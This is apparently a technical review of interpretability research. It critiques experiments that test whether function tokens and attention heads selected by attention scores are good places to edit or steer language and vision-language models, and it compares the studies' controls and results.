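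Neither study separates the two uses of a representation. Almost any noun can follow "the", so a model needs to know the topic there to predict the next word well, and it might hold the information only for that prediction. Zhang and colleagues' training runs fit this explanation. In an 8-billion-parameter model, content tokens that followed a function token had an average loss of 4.27, equivalent to a typical probability of about 1.4%. Those that followed a content token had a loss of 3.08, or about 4.6%. Zhang and colleagues argue that these harder predictions force the model to gather information from the context at function tokens. That is plausible, though some of the gap probably arises because their content tokens include word fragments, and the rest of a partly written word is easy to predict.

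### Steering the final newline

Zhang and colleagues also edited a function token, the newline that ends the prompt, by adding a feature's direction to its representation at layer 26 of the chat version of Gemma2-9B. The unedited model answered "Where is Mount Fuji?" with "Japan". With the Chinese feature, it gave the same answer in Chinese. With the Russia feature, it answered "Russia", and with the Chinese and UK features together, it answered "UK" in Chinese. The model also answered "Moscow State University" with the Russia feature when the prompt asked for a university, so the edit did more than make it write the word "Russia".

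To find a feature, the researchers took one prompt that produced a trait, such as an instruction to answer in Chinese, and 20 prompts that didn't. They added the first prompt's newline representation to the newlines of the other 20, one layer at a time, and kept the layer that most often produced the trait. Then they searched for the smallest set of that representation's strongest features that still produced it. The Mount Fuji question was among the 20 prompts for the Chinese feature, so it isn't an independent test. The researchers give examples of successful steering but no success rates.

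The bigger problem is that the newline is also the last token of the prompt, where the model predicts the first token of its answer. An edit there would probably work even if the prompt ended in a noun. To separate the effect of the token's type from that of its position, one could steer at the final noun of such a prompt, or compare steering at a colon in the middle of a prompt with steering at the word next to it. Zhang and colleagues report neither test. Their result is good evidence that language and country can be edited at the last position in this model, but it doesn't show much about function tokens elsewhere.

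### Removing and replacing function tokens

Razzhigaev and colleagues changed the text instead of the representations. They deleted function tokens from MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in many subjects, and BABILong, which hides relevant facts among thousands of tokens of irrelevant text. Llama 3 8B scored 43.0% on the original MMLU questions, 41.9% without punctuation and 36.5% without stop words (common words such as "the" and "and"). On BABILong, the corresponding scores were 38.8%, 35.9% and 33.1%.

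Deleting a word also removes its meaning and leaves an ungrammatical sentence, so these drops in accuracy may not come from losing information the model stored at that word. To avoid this problem, Razzhigaev and colleagues asked GPT-4o to delete only what the text didn't need. Llama 3 8B's accuracy still fell to 40.3% on MMLU and 36.0% on BABILong. But on BABILong, two of the four models did slightly worse after GPT-4o's selective deletions than after the removal of all stop words and punctuation (31.2% against 31.4% for Mistral 7B, and 30.8% against 32.2% for Qwen2.5-1.5B). A loss of stored information doesn't easily explain this difference, which may reflect noise or mistakes in GPT-4o's editing. The paper also doesn't compare these results with the effect of deleting an equal number of content words.

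Dangal and Shakya did include such a comparison. They chose a content word as the target, replaced every preposition in the d tokens before it with a newline, and measured how far the target's probability fell. As a control, they replaced the same number of randomly chosen content tokens. They repeated the test with articles and with punctuation. The table gives the number of distances d at which replacing the function tokens lowered the target's probability more than the control did.

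| Tokens replaced | GPT-2 | LLaMA-3.2-1B | OPT-1.3B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Articles | 7 of 20 | 8 of 21 | 2 of 21 |
| Prepositions | 7 of 20 | 0 of 21 | 16 of 21 |
| Punctuation | 0 of 20 | 1 of 21 | 0 of 21 |

Only prepositions in OPT-1.3B had a clearly larger effect than the control. With a window of 35 tokens, replacing them lowered the target's probability by 8.8 percentage points, compared with 6.7 for the control. Dangal and Shakya suggest that the models differ because of how they encode word order. LLaMA builds the distance between two tokens into its attention scores, which might make function tokens unnecessary for marking position, while OPT gives each position its own vector. GPT-2 also gives each position its own vector, but it showed no such effect. Dangal and Shakya attribute this to GPT-2 having fewer layers, but the three models differ in many ways, so it is easy to find an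 explanation that fits.

The OPT result, 16 out of 21, is also weaker evidence than it sounds. Replacing prepositions in only the last five tokens lowered the probability by 6.4 points, about two-thirds of the largest drop at any distance. Most of the drop may therefore come from losing prepositions close to the target. For example, a place name like "Paris" is harder to predict without the "in" before it.

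The control probably gets weaker as the window grows. A wider window always includes the nearest preposition, but content tokens chosen at random from it will often not include the nearest content word. This would explain why the control's effect fell from 12.6 points with a window of 5 to 6.8 with a window of 60. Dangal and Shakya interpret the widening gap as a sign that distant words depend on function tokens as relays, but the design could produce much of the gap. A better control would replace content tokens at the same distances from the target as the prepositions.

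The average effects also differed by up to a factor of two between repeat runs of the experiment. The newline is an awkward neutral substitute because Zhang and colleagues count it as a function token and steer a model with it.

### Inserting commas

Dangal and Shakya also added function tokens. Their most successful rule was to place a comma between any two adjacent content words. They describe these positions as approximate clause boundaries, although the rule would also split a phrase such as "prime minister". As a control, they inserted the same number of random content tokens at random positions.

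In GPT-2, at a distance of 80 tokens, the commas lowered the target's probability by 0.7 points and the random tokens lowered it by 2.9. The reported benefit of commas is thus mostly that they do less damage than random words. In OPT-1.3B, the target's probability also fell after the insertions, by 1.0 to 1.5 points. (The caption of their results table treats negative numbers as less damage, but their text treats them as losses of probability.)

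The effect of the commas looks clearer in LLaMA-3.2-3B, but they hardly made the model more likely to produce the right word. At a distance of 50 tokens, they moved the target up 3,294 places in the model's ranking of about 128,000 possible next tokens, compared with 280 for the control, while the probabilities changed by only about 0.00001.

As Dangal and Shakya acknowledge, the comparison changes both the token, from a comma to a random word, and its position, from between two content words to a random place. Commas at regular intervals of 10 or 20 tokens did worse than commas placed by the rule, so position seems to matter. Putting random words in the same places as the commas would have shown whether the type of token matters too.

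Dangal and Shakya found no clear benefit from directing more attention to existing function tokens. They argue that new commas should still help because a new comma passes through every layer and forms its own representation of the text before it, while extra attention only draws more from representations that are already fixed. This is reasonable, but they applied their attention bias at every layer. Changing attention at layer 1 alters the representations that enter layer 2, so the existing representations were not really fixed.

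The explanation would be easy to test by replacing a new comma's representation with one from a comma in an unrelated text. The replacement should remove the benefit if the comma helps because of what its representation contains, but do little harm if the comma helps just by marking a boundary. They do not report this experiment.

### Sentiment at commas

Tigges, Hollinsworth and colleagues (2023) provide the best evidence that later tokens use information from a comma, in *Linear Representations of Sentiment in Large Language Models*. They gave Pythia-2.8B short stories in which one person loves parties and another hates them. Each story ended with an invitation to a gala and a phrase such as "John feels very". They measured the difference between the model's scores for "excited" and "nervous".

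One experiment used activation patching to replace the value vectors at "John hates parties," with those from a version in which John loves parties. Patching the phrase and its comma reduced the difference between the scores by 75%. Patching only the commas reduced it by 37%, about as much as patching only the words before them, which reduced it by 38%.

The researchers kept the attention weights fixed throughout, because otherwise the model could have stopped attending to the altered commas. The 37% therefore measures what the heads copy from the commas in a normal run. An ordinary edit would let the attention weights change, so its effect could be smaller.

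The full stops became more important as more text followed them. In a similar experiment, the researchers put irrelevant text, such as a description of John's hat, after each statement about parties. Without this text, patching the full stops had 0.29 times the effect of patching the phrases before them. The ratio rose to 0.63 with 10 irrelevant tokens and 1.15 with 22. This is consistent with the model relying on summaries when the original words are far away.

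In this case, attention would have been a good guide to where to edit. The heads that supplied information about John's mood attended mainly to the comma after his preference, and weighting attention by the length of the value vectors did not change this.

Tigges and colleagues then tested real film reviews that contained at least one comma and that Pythia-2.8B had classified correctly. They first found a single direction in the model's representations that separates positive from negative text. The table shows what happened when they removed this direction or replaced the commas' entire representations.

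| Edit | Fall in accuracy (percentage points) | Fall in score difference |
|---|---|---|
| Remove the sentiment direction at every token | 38 | 71% |
| Remove the sentiment direction at commas only | 18 | 18% |
| Replace each comma's representation with the average comma's | 19 | 17% |
| Remove random directions at every token | Less than 1 | Less than 1% |

The second and third edits had almost the same effect, so nearly everything the commas contributed to this task seems to have come from the sentiment direction. The researchers conclude that nearly half of the model's use of that direction depends on the commas. This is true for accuracy (18 of 38 points), but the share is only about a quarter for the difference in scores.

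The comparison with random directions shows that the effect is specific to sentiment, but the researchers do not report removing the sentiment direction from the same number of other tokens. Removing it from neutral words such as "film" might have had as large an effect. They found a summary on a noun in GPT-2 small. In "I thought this movie was great, I loved it. Conclusion: This movie is", attention heads copied sentiment to the second "movie", and later heads read it from there. In the party stories, Pythia also gathered information at the repeated name "John" and the verb "feels". Models can store summaries at content tokens too, so looking only at function tokens would miss some of them.

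### Full stops in logic puzzles

In *Punctuation and Predicates in Language Models*, Chauhan, Chaudhary and colleagues (2025) looked for summaries of facts and rules. They trained three small models to answer "true", "false" or "unknown" to puzzles such as "Harry is tall. Tall people are round. Is Harry round?" They set the representations of the full stops and question mark to zero, one layer at a time, to see whether the model needed them. They also set the representations of all the other tokens to zero instead, to see whether punctuation was enough.

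Punctuation was both necessary and sufficient in 5 of 12 layers in GPT-2 small, 1 of 24 layers in a DeepSeek model with 1.3 billion parameters, and no layers in Gemma 2B. Chauhan et al. (2026), the peer-reviewed version, contains the same conclusion.

Most of the GPT-2 result comes from the question mark. In the last five layers, accuracy stayed high when the researchers kept only the question mark and fell sharply when they removed only it. But the question mark is the last token in their example, so this result has the same problem as the newline. If a model answers from its last token, after the final layer only that token's representation can affect the answer, whatever the token is.

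If DeepSeek and Gemma also answered from the question mark, then by the same reasoning the final layer should have been necessary and sufficient in those models too. It wasn't, so the models may differ in where they read out the answer as well as in how they use punctuation.

The full stops were necessary in GPT-2's first five layers, but this result is hard to interpret. In one of those layers, accuracy was high when the researchers kept only the question mark, yet low when they removed only the full stops. When they kept the question mark and gradually restored the other words, but not the full stops, accuracy fell. They suggest that the other words dilute the question mark. Replacing tokens' representations with zeros may also have disrupted later layers, which is a general risk with ablation.

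Another of their experiments avoids both problems. The researchers took the representation of the first full stop from a prompt that began "Ben is purple." and inserted it into one that began "Dave is nice." They then asked the model, "Is Ben purple?" If the full stop's representation contained a summary of its sentence, the model should have answered as if it had read "Ben is purple."

In DeepSeek, this happened in about 60% of cases at layer 4, compared with about 20% at the layers before and after. The 20% is probably close to the rate without any edit, because editing the representation of a full stop in the middle of a prompt can't affect the answer after the final layer. GPT-2's rate also peaked at layer 4, while Gemma was almost unaffected.

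When the researchers instead swapped the words of the first sentence and left its full stop alone, the effect fell sharply by the same layer in both GPT-2 and DeepSeek. This suggests that information about the sentence moves from its words to its full stop in the early layers. *GPT-2 Small Fine-Tuned on Logical Reasoning Summarizes Information on Punctuation Tokens* (Chauhan and Geiger, 2024) had already reported that GPT-2 gathers information about sentences and rules at full stops after similar training.

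Swapping content words worked at different layers, mainly early ones. In rules of the form "If Dave is nice then he is happy", the researchers replaced the representation of "happy" with that of another word. GPT-2 adopted the new rule in about 50% of cases when the swap was made at the first layer, but only about 5% by layer 6. In Gemma, the rate started at about 25% and dropped around layer 7. Early edits to content words therefore seem to have had some effect in Gemma, where swapping the full stop had almost none.

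### Which function tokens are usable sites

In Pythia-2.8B, sentiment can be edited at commas and full stops, especially when the words that express it are far from where the model uses it. Simple facts can be edited at a full stop in GPT-2 small and the 1.3-billion-parameter DeepSeek model after training on logic puzzles, but only near layer 4. An editor who tried layer 10 would probably conclude, wrongly, that the full stop never held the fact. In Gemma 2B, the evidence is against editing facts at full stops. For language and country, the only successful edits were at the end of the prompt in Gemma2-9B.

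These results can be explained without assuming that the model treats function tokens as a special class. A comma or full stop is a convenient place to store a summary because it often comes just after a complete statement, and the second "movie" and the repeated "John" are convenient for similar reasons. In the introspection study by Zou and colleagues, the heads also read from "TOKEN", a noun that worked as a separator. The missing experiment is to swap representations at a comma and at a neutral noun that come equally soon after the same statement. If both swaps changed the answer equally often, someone choosing where to edit would do better to look for the end of a statement than for a function token.

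## Whether heads chosen by their attention are the right heads to edit

Researchers also use attention to choose which heads to edit. Their clearest success is with vision-language models, which turn each patch of an image into a token that the language model can attend to. In *Gaze Heads*, Gandikota and Bau (2026) looked for heads that attend to whichever part of an image the model is describing. They could usually choose which part the model described by redirecting 100 of these heads.

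### Gaze heads

Gandikota and Bau showed Qwen3-VL-8B, a model with 1,152 heads, comic strips of six panels and asked what was happening in each panel in turn. For every head, they recorded how much attention the last token of the prompt gave to each panel. Let Aₖⱼ be the attention mass on panel j when the question is about panel k, averaged over 500 strips. The head's gaze score is

G = (1/6) Σₖ Aₖₖ

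which is its average attention mass on the panel the question asks about.

They then asked the model what was happening in the strip as a whole while editing the 100 heads with the highest scores, most of them in layers 20 to 28. In these heads, they added a very large number to the attention scores of one panel's tokens before the softmax and subtracted it from those of the other five panels, so the heads attended almost entirely to the chosen panel. On 500 new strips, the answer described that panel in 83.1% of trials, compared with 16.7% for guessing. When they edited all the heads this way, the rate was 0.9%, because the model stopped producing coherent text.

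Gandikota and Bau also ran the edit on heads chosen using two earlier attention scores. One ranks heads by their total attention to the image, and the other is higher for heads whose attention falls on a small part of it. The random heads come from layers 20 to 35.

| Heads edited | Gaze score | Total attention to image | Concentrated attention | Random heads |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 45.3% | 10.0% | 24.3% | 9.8% |
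| 50 | 63.2% | 36.2% | 41.7% | 15.7% |
| 100 | 83.1% | 69.0% | 60.2% | 14.6% |
| 200 | 73.0% | 58.2% | 58.8% | 13.5% |

The choice of score matters most when few heads are selected. With 100 heads, even total attention to the image works fairly well, although only 13 heads rank in the top 100 on all three scores. The figure for randomly chosen heads rose to 38.6% when Gandikota and Bau drew them from the half of the model's heads with the lowest gaze scores, but that is still far below 83.1%.

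The method reached 63% to 73% in six other models, including three other sizes of Qwen3-VL. It did much worse in LLaVA-1.5 (39.0%), LLaVA-NeXT (35.3%) and Bunny (8.3%). In these three models, the vision encoder, the part that processes the image, stayed frozen. Gandikota and Bau suggest that gaze heads may develop only when developers train the encoder together with the language model.

The Bunny result is doubtful. Das repeated the experiment with the same comics and score, and accuracy was 38.3% with the panels in a row and 40.8% with them in a grid. Cropping the row to its centre, which leaves only parts of two panels visible, reduced accuracy to 15.8%. Das could not determine whether the original experiment cropped its images this way. If Bunny does have gaze heads, it is no longer good evidence that a frozen encoder prevents them.

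### Two scores from the same attention

Das also tested the gaze score on three audio language models, in the experiment with six speakers. Das calls the score a head's mass and compares it with a second score, selectivity, which divides by the head's total attention to the audio:

selectivity = (1/6) Σₖ (Aₖₖ / Σⱼ Aₖⱼ)

Here k is the speaker the question is about. Mass measures how much attention that speaker receives, while selectivity measures what fraction of the head's attention to the audio goes to that speaker. The two can rank heads differently, as with these invented heads.

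| | Attention to speaker asked about | Attention to each other speaker | Total attention to audio | Mass | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Head A | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.60 | 0.10 | 0.17 |
| Head B | 0.04 | 0.002 | 0.05 | 0.04 | 0.80 |

Head A attends equally to all six speakers regardless of the question, while head B's attention depends on the question. Ranking the heads by attention mass still puts head A first.

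This is likely to happen often. If a head's total attention to the audio is the same for every question, its mass equals that total multiplied by its selectivity. Selectivity is about 0.17 for a head that attends the same way whatever the question, and it can't exceed 1, which is about six times as high. Total attention can vary much more than sixfold between heads, so it can easily determine the ranking. In Das's three models, mass had a rank correlation of 0.84 to 0.94 with total attention to the audio and −0.10 to 0.36 with selectivity.

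Gandikota and Bau had a good reason to prefer mass to selectivity, because a head can be highly selective while hardly using the image. For example, a head that gives 0.0004 of its attention to the right panel and 0.0001 to the others has a selectivity of 0.8. This risk turned out not to be serious in the audio models, where the median head among the hundred most selective paid more attention to the audio than at least 60% of all the model's heads did.

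The table shows how often editing the top hundred heads in each ranking made the model describe the speaker Das had chosen. The two random sets of a hundred heads come from the same range of layers as the top hundred in the selectivity ranking.

| Model | Heads in both top hundreds | Ranked by mass | Ranked by selectivity | Two random hundreds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-Audio | 69 | 64.7% | 98.3% | 6.0%, 15.3% |
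| SALMONN | 37 | 80.7% | 90.7% | 17.0%, 18.7% |
| Ultravox | 4 | 1.7% | 99.0% | 45.3%, 52.7% |

Choosing heads by selectivity worked better than choosing them by mass in all three models, but choosing by mass still worked far better than choosing at random in two of them. In Ultravox, editing the heads with the highest mass made the model describe the chosen speaker less often than it did without an edit (8.0% of trials). With this edit, the model's description matched none of the speakers in 69.7% of trials, compared with 40.0% without an edit and 1.0% when the heads were chosen by selectivity.

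The Ultravox gap may be due to the heads' depth rather than their mass. The heads chosen by mass are in layer 6 on average, and those chosen by selectivity are in layer 23. Forcing any hundred early heads to attend to one speaker might wreck the description, but Das did not test this by editing random heads from the same early layers. Another of Das's comparisons suggests that depth matters more than mass. Among the heads chosen by selectivity, the half that attended more to the audio steered less well (64.7% against 85.0%), but the difference disappeared when Das matched the halves by depth.

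Whatever the explanation, anyone choosing Ultravox's heads by attention mass would have picked those early heads, and the edit would have failed. Weighting attention by the length of the value vectors, as Kobayashi and colleagues proposed, would not have made the edit work. This weighting raised the accuracy of the mass ranking from 1.7% to 16.0%, and including the output matrix raised it to 20.3%.

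Das also ran three tests on vision-language models, two on Bunny and one on Qwen2-VL. Heads ranked by mass beat a single random draw of heads in all three, though only narrowly in Qwen2-VL (17.5% against 6.7%). Ranking by selectivity clearly beat ranking by mass in Qwen2-VL and did about as well in Bunny. The 17.5% isn't directly comparable with the 66.2% that Gandikota and Bau report for a model of that name, because Das compressed the model to 4-bit precision and used a stricter judge that could decline to match an answer to any panel.

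### Heads that also work in a text-only model

Each audio model produces its descriptions with a text model, called its backbone. Das gave the backbone a written version of the task, with six transcribed passages, and ranked its heads by selectivity. For Qwen2-Audio, Das used a related text model because the exact backbone was not available separately.

Das then edited the heads at the same positions in the audio models. The models described the chosen speaker in 95.0% of trials for Qwen2-Audio, 85.0% for Ultravox and 80.8% for SALMONN. Editing a hundred random heads instead gave 12.5%, 45.0% and 15.0%. The audio and text rankings shared 66 to 74 of their top hundred heads, compared with about 20 expected by chance.

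This is good evidence that selectivity finds heads with a general role in following a question, because a score that only reflected quirks of the audio task would not transfer so well. But the exact choice of heads made only a small difference in Ultravox, where the 71 heads in both rankings reached 95.0% alone and three random sets of 71 from the audio ranking's top hundred averaged 91.7%. Reducing the number of heads had a larger effect in a smaller test on the same model, where accuracy fell from 98.3% with the top hundred to 69.2% with the top fifty.

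### Where the extra attention comes from

Das applied the same kind of edit used on the gaze heads to Ultravox and measured where the chosen speaker's added attention came from. With a constant of B = 5, steering worked in 98.7% of trials, almost as well as with B = 10,000, but only 17% of the added attention came from the other speakers. About 42% came from the text of the prompt and 41% from the attention sink. With B = 2, 82% came from the other speakers.

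The softmax can produce this change even in a single head. Suppose a head gives 0.01 of its attention to the chosen speaker, 0.07 to the other five together, and 0.92 to the prompt and the sink. With B = 2, the chosen speaker's share rises to about 0.07, and around 95% of the gain comes from the other speakers. With B = 5, it rises to about 0.62, and nearly 90% of the gain comes from the prompt and the sink, because the other speakers started with only 0.07.

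The edited heads therefore copy far more from the audio than they normally would. The high accuracy shows that editing these heads can control the description, but not that the model normally chooses a speaker by shifting their attention this way. The same caution probably applies to Gandikota and Bau's edit, which was equivalent to B = 10,000. In their model, a strength of 10 gave 79.8% and a strength of 1 gave only 33.2%.

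### How much random controls vary

In Ultravox, 29 of the hundred heads that ranked highest on audio were not among the top hundred on text. Editing only those 29 heads steered the description in 38.3% of trials. To judge whether this was better than chance, Das drew five random sets of 29 heads, each with the same number of heads in each layer as the original set. Editing these sets steered the description in 0.8%, 15.8%, 32.5%, 38.3% and 65.0% of trials.

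A researcher who drew only one random set would conclude that the 29 heads were much better than random if it was the first set, and much worse if it was the last. In Qwen2-Audio, five random sets of 34 heads all gave results between 13.3% and 15.8%. Das couldn't explain why the spread differed so much between models, and larger sets did not consistently reduce it. Researchers therefore can't know in advance whether one random set will be enough.

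Even five random draws are weak evidence when the results are close. A set of heads that was no different from a random one would still beat all five draws one time in six. Reducing that chance to one in twenty takes 19 draws.

Some of the gaps above are too large for this to matter much. In Ultravox, the hundred heads chosen by selectivity reached 99.0%, while the best of ten random sets with the same number of heads from each layer reached 66.3%. The comparison in LLaVA-NeXT is much less secure, with 35.3% for gaze heads and 26.7% for random heads. Das's result for the mass ranking in Qwen2-VL is also weak, with an advantage of 10.8 points over one random draw.

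### Heads found by patching

In *How VLMs Plan What's Next*, Gandikota, Sen Sharma and colleagues (2026) compared the published gaze heads with heads they found by activation patching. They gave Qwen3-VL-8B images of a row of panels, each containing a shape and a letter, and asked questions such as "What is the letter inside the star?" At the colon just before the answer, they replaced one head's query with the query from another run, in which the answer was in a different panel. If the head helps direct the model to a panel, the model should become more likely to give the letter in that other panel of the original image.

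The researchers kept the 32 heads with the largest effects. On new examples, patching the queries of all 32 moved the answer to the other panel in 74.0% of cases, compared with 64.2% for the top 100 gaze heads. Those 100 included 23 of the 32, so choosing heads by their attention captured most of the heads that mattered, but also 77 others that seem to have added little or got in the way.

The comparison favours patching, because the researchers chose the 32 heads for their effect on this exact task, while the gaze heads were chosen using questions about comic strips. Selecting heads on tasks that asked for a shape or an object instead of a letter also gave a partly different set. Ranking heads by attention on the letter task would make the comparison fairer.

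The gaze score also covers only one step of the process. Gandikota and colleagues found 16 heads that act earlier, at the word "star", and identify which panel the question refers to. Patching these heads' outputs changed the answer in 85.9% of cases. Another 16 heads carry this information from "star" to the colon. The gaze score measures attention from the last token of the prompt to the image, so it can't detect what the first group does at "star". It also wouldn't be expected to rank the second group highly, because those heads attend to a word.

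Switching off a head may have little effect even if redirecting it works well. When the researchers stopped the 32 heads from attending to the image, the model still gave the right letter in 88.2% of cases, because tokens between "star" and the colon also held information about it.

### Induction heads and function-vector heads

*Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?* (Yin and Steinhardt, 2025) provides the best comparison for text-only models. In-context learning is a model's ability to pick up a task from examples in the prompt. For instance, given "hot: cold, big: small, fast:", the model should answer "slow". Researchers have proposed two types of head to explain this ability. They identify one type by its attention and the other by its effect.

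An induction head attends to the token that followed an earlier occurrence of the current one. At the second "Aunt" in the passage about Aunt Sally, it would attend to the first "Sally". To find such heads, Yin and Steinhardt gave each model a sequence of 50 random tokens followed by a copy of it. A head's induction score is the average attention from each token in the copy to the token that came after it in the original sequence.

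A function-vector head carries information about the task. To find these heads, the researchers shuffled the answers in the examples, so that "hot" might be paired with "small". They then replaced one head's output with its average output on correctly paired examples. The head's function-vector score is how much this raises the model's probability for the right answer.

The study compared the top 2% of heads on each score in 12 models with 70 million to 7 billion parameters. In seven models, the two groups had no heads in common, and in the other five they overlapped by 5% to 15%. But heads in either group usually ranked around the 90th to 95th percentile on the other score.

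This correlation can make an attention score look like a better guide to which heads matter than it is. When Yin and Steinhardt removed induction heads (by replacing their outputs with averages), accuracy on new tasks fell more than when they removed random heads. They then repeated the test without removing any of the top 2% of function-vector heads. In models with more than a billion parameters, removing induction heads then did about as little damage as removing random ones. Removing function-vector heads still did substantial damage, even when the top induction heads were kept. The apparent importance of induction heads had come mostly from heads that scored highly on both measures.

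Ranking heads by effect worked better here, but the test favored it, because the researchers measured effects on tasks similar to the test tasks and induction scores on random tokens. Yin and Steinhardt also measured how much better a model predicts the 500th token of a text than the 50th. In models with more than 345 million parameters, removing induction heads affected this measure more than removing function-vector heads did. Heads with high induction scores therefore seem to matter for some uses of earlier text, though not for learning a task from examples.

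The second measure is also flawed, because it can improve while the model gets worse at prediction. *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (2022), which used this measure in the original case for induction heads, notes that removing most other heads appeared to increase in-context learning. This is probably because damage to the model's ordinary predictions leaves more for the earlier text to improve.

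Choosing heads by the size of their effect can also pick the wrong ones if researchers ignore the effect's direction. Das reports that Wang (2026) found that some function-vector heads promote the right answer and others work against it. On one task, ranking heads by effect size mostly picked out heads that work against the right answer, and removing them increased the model's preference for that answer.

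Similar work is under way on retrieval heads, which fetch relevant information from a long text. Das cites Gema, Alex and Minervini (2026), who score these heads by how much they contribute to the output instead of by attention alone. Das also cites Lin and colleagues (2026), who argue that the heads that do the retrieving change from one generated token to the next. If so, any fixed list of heads will be wrong some of the time, however the heads are scored.

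### Heads that do almost nothing

Attention scores can also help find heads that a model doesn't need, such as those that attend almost only to a sink with a short value vector. Sandoval-Segura, Wang and colleagues (2025) tested this idea in 14 models with 0.5 to 14 billion parameters in *Identifying and Evaluating Inactive Heads in Pretrained LLMs*. They compared 12 ways of scoring heads and, for each question in the MMLU exam, zeroed the outputs of the heads that seemed inactive.

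When the researchers picked heads by their attention to the first token, they could remove an average of 4.6% of heads while keeping accuracy within one percentage point of the original. With the best of the other 11 scores, they could remove 12.2%. This comparison slightly favours the other scores, because they chose the best one for each model after seeing the results. However, a single score, which compares the average length of a head's output with that of other heads in the same layer, was the best of the 12 in eight of the 14 models.

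The difference was largest in the OLMo-2 models. In three of the four, attention to the first token identified only about 2% of heads as removable, compared with 19% to 21% for the best alternative. Attention was also a less consistent measure across datasets. To label 15% of heads in one OLMo-2 model as inactive, the researchers had to set the attention threshold at 0.08 for MMLU and 0.27 for PIQA, a test of everyday physical reasoning. The thresholds for the length of a head's output were 0.46 and 0.44 times the layer's average.

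An inactive head could still be useful to edit, because the size of its current output doesn't measure what it would do with different attention. In the Ultravox heads that Das redirected, much of the redirected attention had been on the sink.

### Heads picked from whole attention patterns

The scores so far measure attention to particular tokens, so someone has to decide in advance which tokens matter. Katzy, Popescu and colleagues (2026), in *Automated Attention Pattern Discovery at Scale in Large Language Models*, avoided this by treating each attention map as an image. They used StarCoder2 models with 3, 7 and 15 billion parameters to complete Java code. One program grouped similar attention maps, and a second program predicted from each head's group whether the completion would be correct. The second program was right 55% to 70% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

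The researchers then set the outputs of the heads that most influenced this prediction to zero. They tested 1,000 completions that the model had originally got right and 1,000 that it had got wrong. The best result came when the largest model predicted the end of a line: the number of correct answers rose by 271, or 13.6% of the 2,000 cases.

This gain would probably be smaller in normal use, because on many tasks the models make fewer mistakes than in this balanced sample. Suppose the edit corrected 300 of the wrong answers and spoiled 29 of the right ones. For a model that is normally right 80% of the time, the same rates would raise accuracy by less than 4 points. The reported gain is also the best result from several tasks, models and numbers of heads.

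The attention maps seem to identify heads that matter. Removing a few hundred of them made the models get every answer wrong, while removing random heads caused only a gradual decline. But accuracy improved at first whether the researchers removed the heads most associated with correct answers or those most associated with wrong ones. If the first group helped the models, removing it should have lowered accuracy. The method therefore seems better at finding influential heads than at predicting the effect of removing them.

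### Redirecting a head and changing a representation

Most of the edits above change where heads attend or remove their outputs. Gandikota and Bau also tried adding a steering vector to the model's representations. They used the average difference between its representations of prompts that began "Read the comic in reverse" and prompts that didn't. Adding this vector at any one layer from 20 to 28 made the model count the panels from the right. Most of the gaze heads are in the same layers, so in this case the attention score would have been a good guide to where to add the vector.

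However, redirecting attention could select any panel, while a vector added in the same layers could reliably produce only one reordering. Gandikota and Bau made a vector in the same way for each of the 720 possible orders of six panels. Only the vector for reverse order worked well (91.3%), while the others reached about 40%. The model could follow the other orders, since it followed all 720 perfectly when the prompt spelled them out.

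Gandikota and colleagues provide a more direct comparison. Besides patching the heads' queries, which changes where the heads attend, they replaced the value vectors that the heads copied from the image with those from another image. The model should then give the letter in that other image. It did so in 93.7% of cases with the 32 heads found by patching, but in only 50.0% with the top 100 gaze heads. When the edit changed the queries instead, the gaze heads came within 10 points of the heads found by patching.

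The choice of heads can also matter for steering with function vectors. Yin and Steinhardt note that earlier researchers extracted these vectors from particular heads and added them to a model's representations, which made it perform a task without any examples. Those researchers chose the heads by their effect on the output. To test whether choosing heads by their attention works as well, one could build vectors from the top induction heads in the same way and compare the results.

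Selectivity is the best-supported score for choosing heads when redirecting attention, provided that the heads also give a reasonable amount of attention to the relevant tokens. Mass is usable in many models but fails badly in Ultravox. None of these experiments establishes that heads ranked by attention are the right source of a steering vector or the right place to add one.

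## Whether a shift in attention marks a place to intervene

Steering a model, editing it or rewording its prompt usually changes some of its attention weights. Researchers can compare the weights from two runs to find the tokens, heads and layers where they differ most, which are candidates for intervention. The attention shift in those places may help produce a change in the model's behaviour, result from an earlier change, or occur alongside the change in behaviour without contributing to it.

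Suppose that adding a vector at layer 5 changes a model's answer and makes a head at layer 20 attend to a different token. The attention shift may cause the new answer, because the head now copies from that token. It may also be a side effect, if the vector changes the answer some other way, for example through the MLPs.

In both cases, the vector also causes the shift in attention. A head's attention weights can differ between two runs of the same text only if something earlier in the model differs or someone has edited the head itself. The shift at layer 20 is therefore evidence that the vector's effects have reached that head, but not that layer 20 is a good place to add a vector.

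### Swapping the attention weights

To find out whether a shift carries the change, researchers can swap attention weights between the two runs while each run keeps its own value vectors. Write a and v for the attention weights and value vectors in the original run, and a′ and v′ for those in the altered run. The difference in what a head copies has two parts:

Σⱼ a′ⱼv′ⱼ − Σⱼ aⱼvⱼ = Σⱼ (a′ⱼ − aⱼ)vⱼ + Σⱼ a′ⱼ(v′ⱼ − vⱼ)

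The first sum on the right comes from the shift in where the head attends, and the second from changes in the content. Putting a′ into the original run adds only the first sum. If the shift causes the change in behavior, this swap should make the original run start to behave like the altered one, and putting a into the altered run should undo the change. If the shift only accompanies the change, neither swap should have much effect.

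Finding where the change began requires a different experiment, such as steering one layer at a time to see at which layers steering shifts the head's attention.

### Both swaps in looped transformers

Wu and colleagues provide the clearest test in their September 2026 preprint on looped transformers. They put attention weights from a steered run into an unsteered run, and weights from an unsteered run into a steered one. They steered their graph models, which had already found the node eight links from a starting point, to move one link further. They steered Ouro to say who holds a letter after eight handovers. The table shows how often each model was right.

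| Model | No steering | Attention weights from the steered run only | Steering, but with unsteered attention weights | Full steering |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Graph models | 39.2% | 61.6% | 68.1% | 99.7% |
| Ouro | 0% | 96.9% | 0% | 98.0% |

In the graph models, steering raised accuracy by 60.5 percentage points. The steered attention weights alone produced 22.4 of those points, or about 37%. Removing them from the steered run lowered accuracy by 31.6 points, or about 52% of the gain. The two shares differ because the same shift in attention multiplies different value vectors in the two runs, and later calculations differ too. Steering's other effects alone produced 28.9 points, and the remaining 9.2 points required both those effects and the steered attention weights.

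These percentages cover only part of the models' attention. The graph models have two layers that they run repeatedly. The researchers swapped the attention weights only in the second layer, at the position where the model answers. Steering could also have changed attention in the first layer.

The results for the graph models are averages over three models that responded differently. In one, the steered attention weights raised accuracy from 68.3% to 93.8%, and the steered weights of a single head raised it to 89.4%. In the other two, accuracy must have risen from about 25% to 45% on average.

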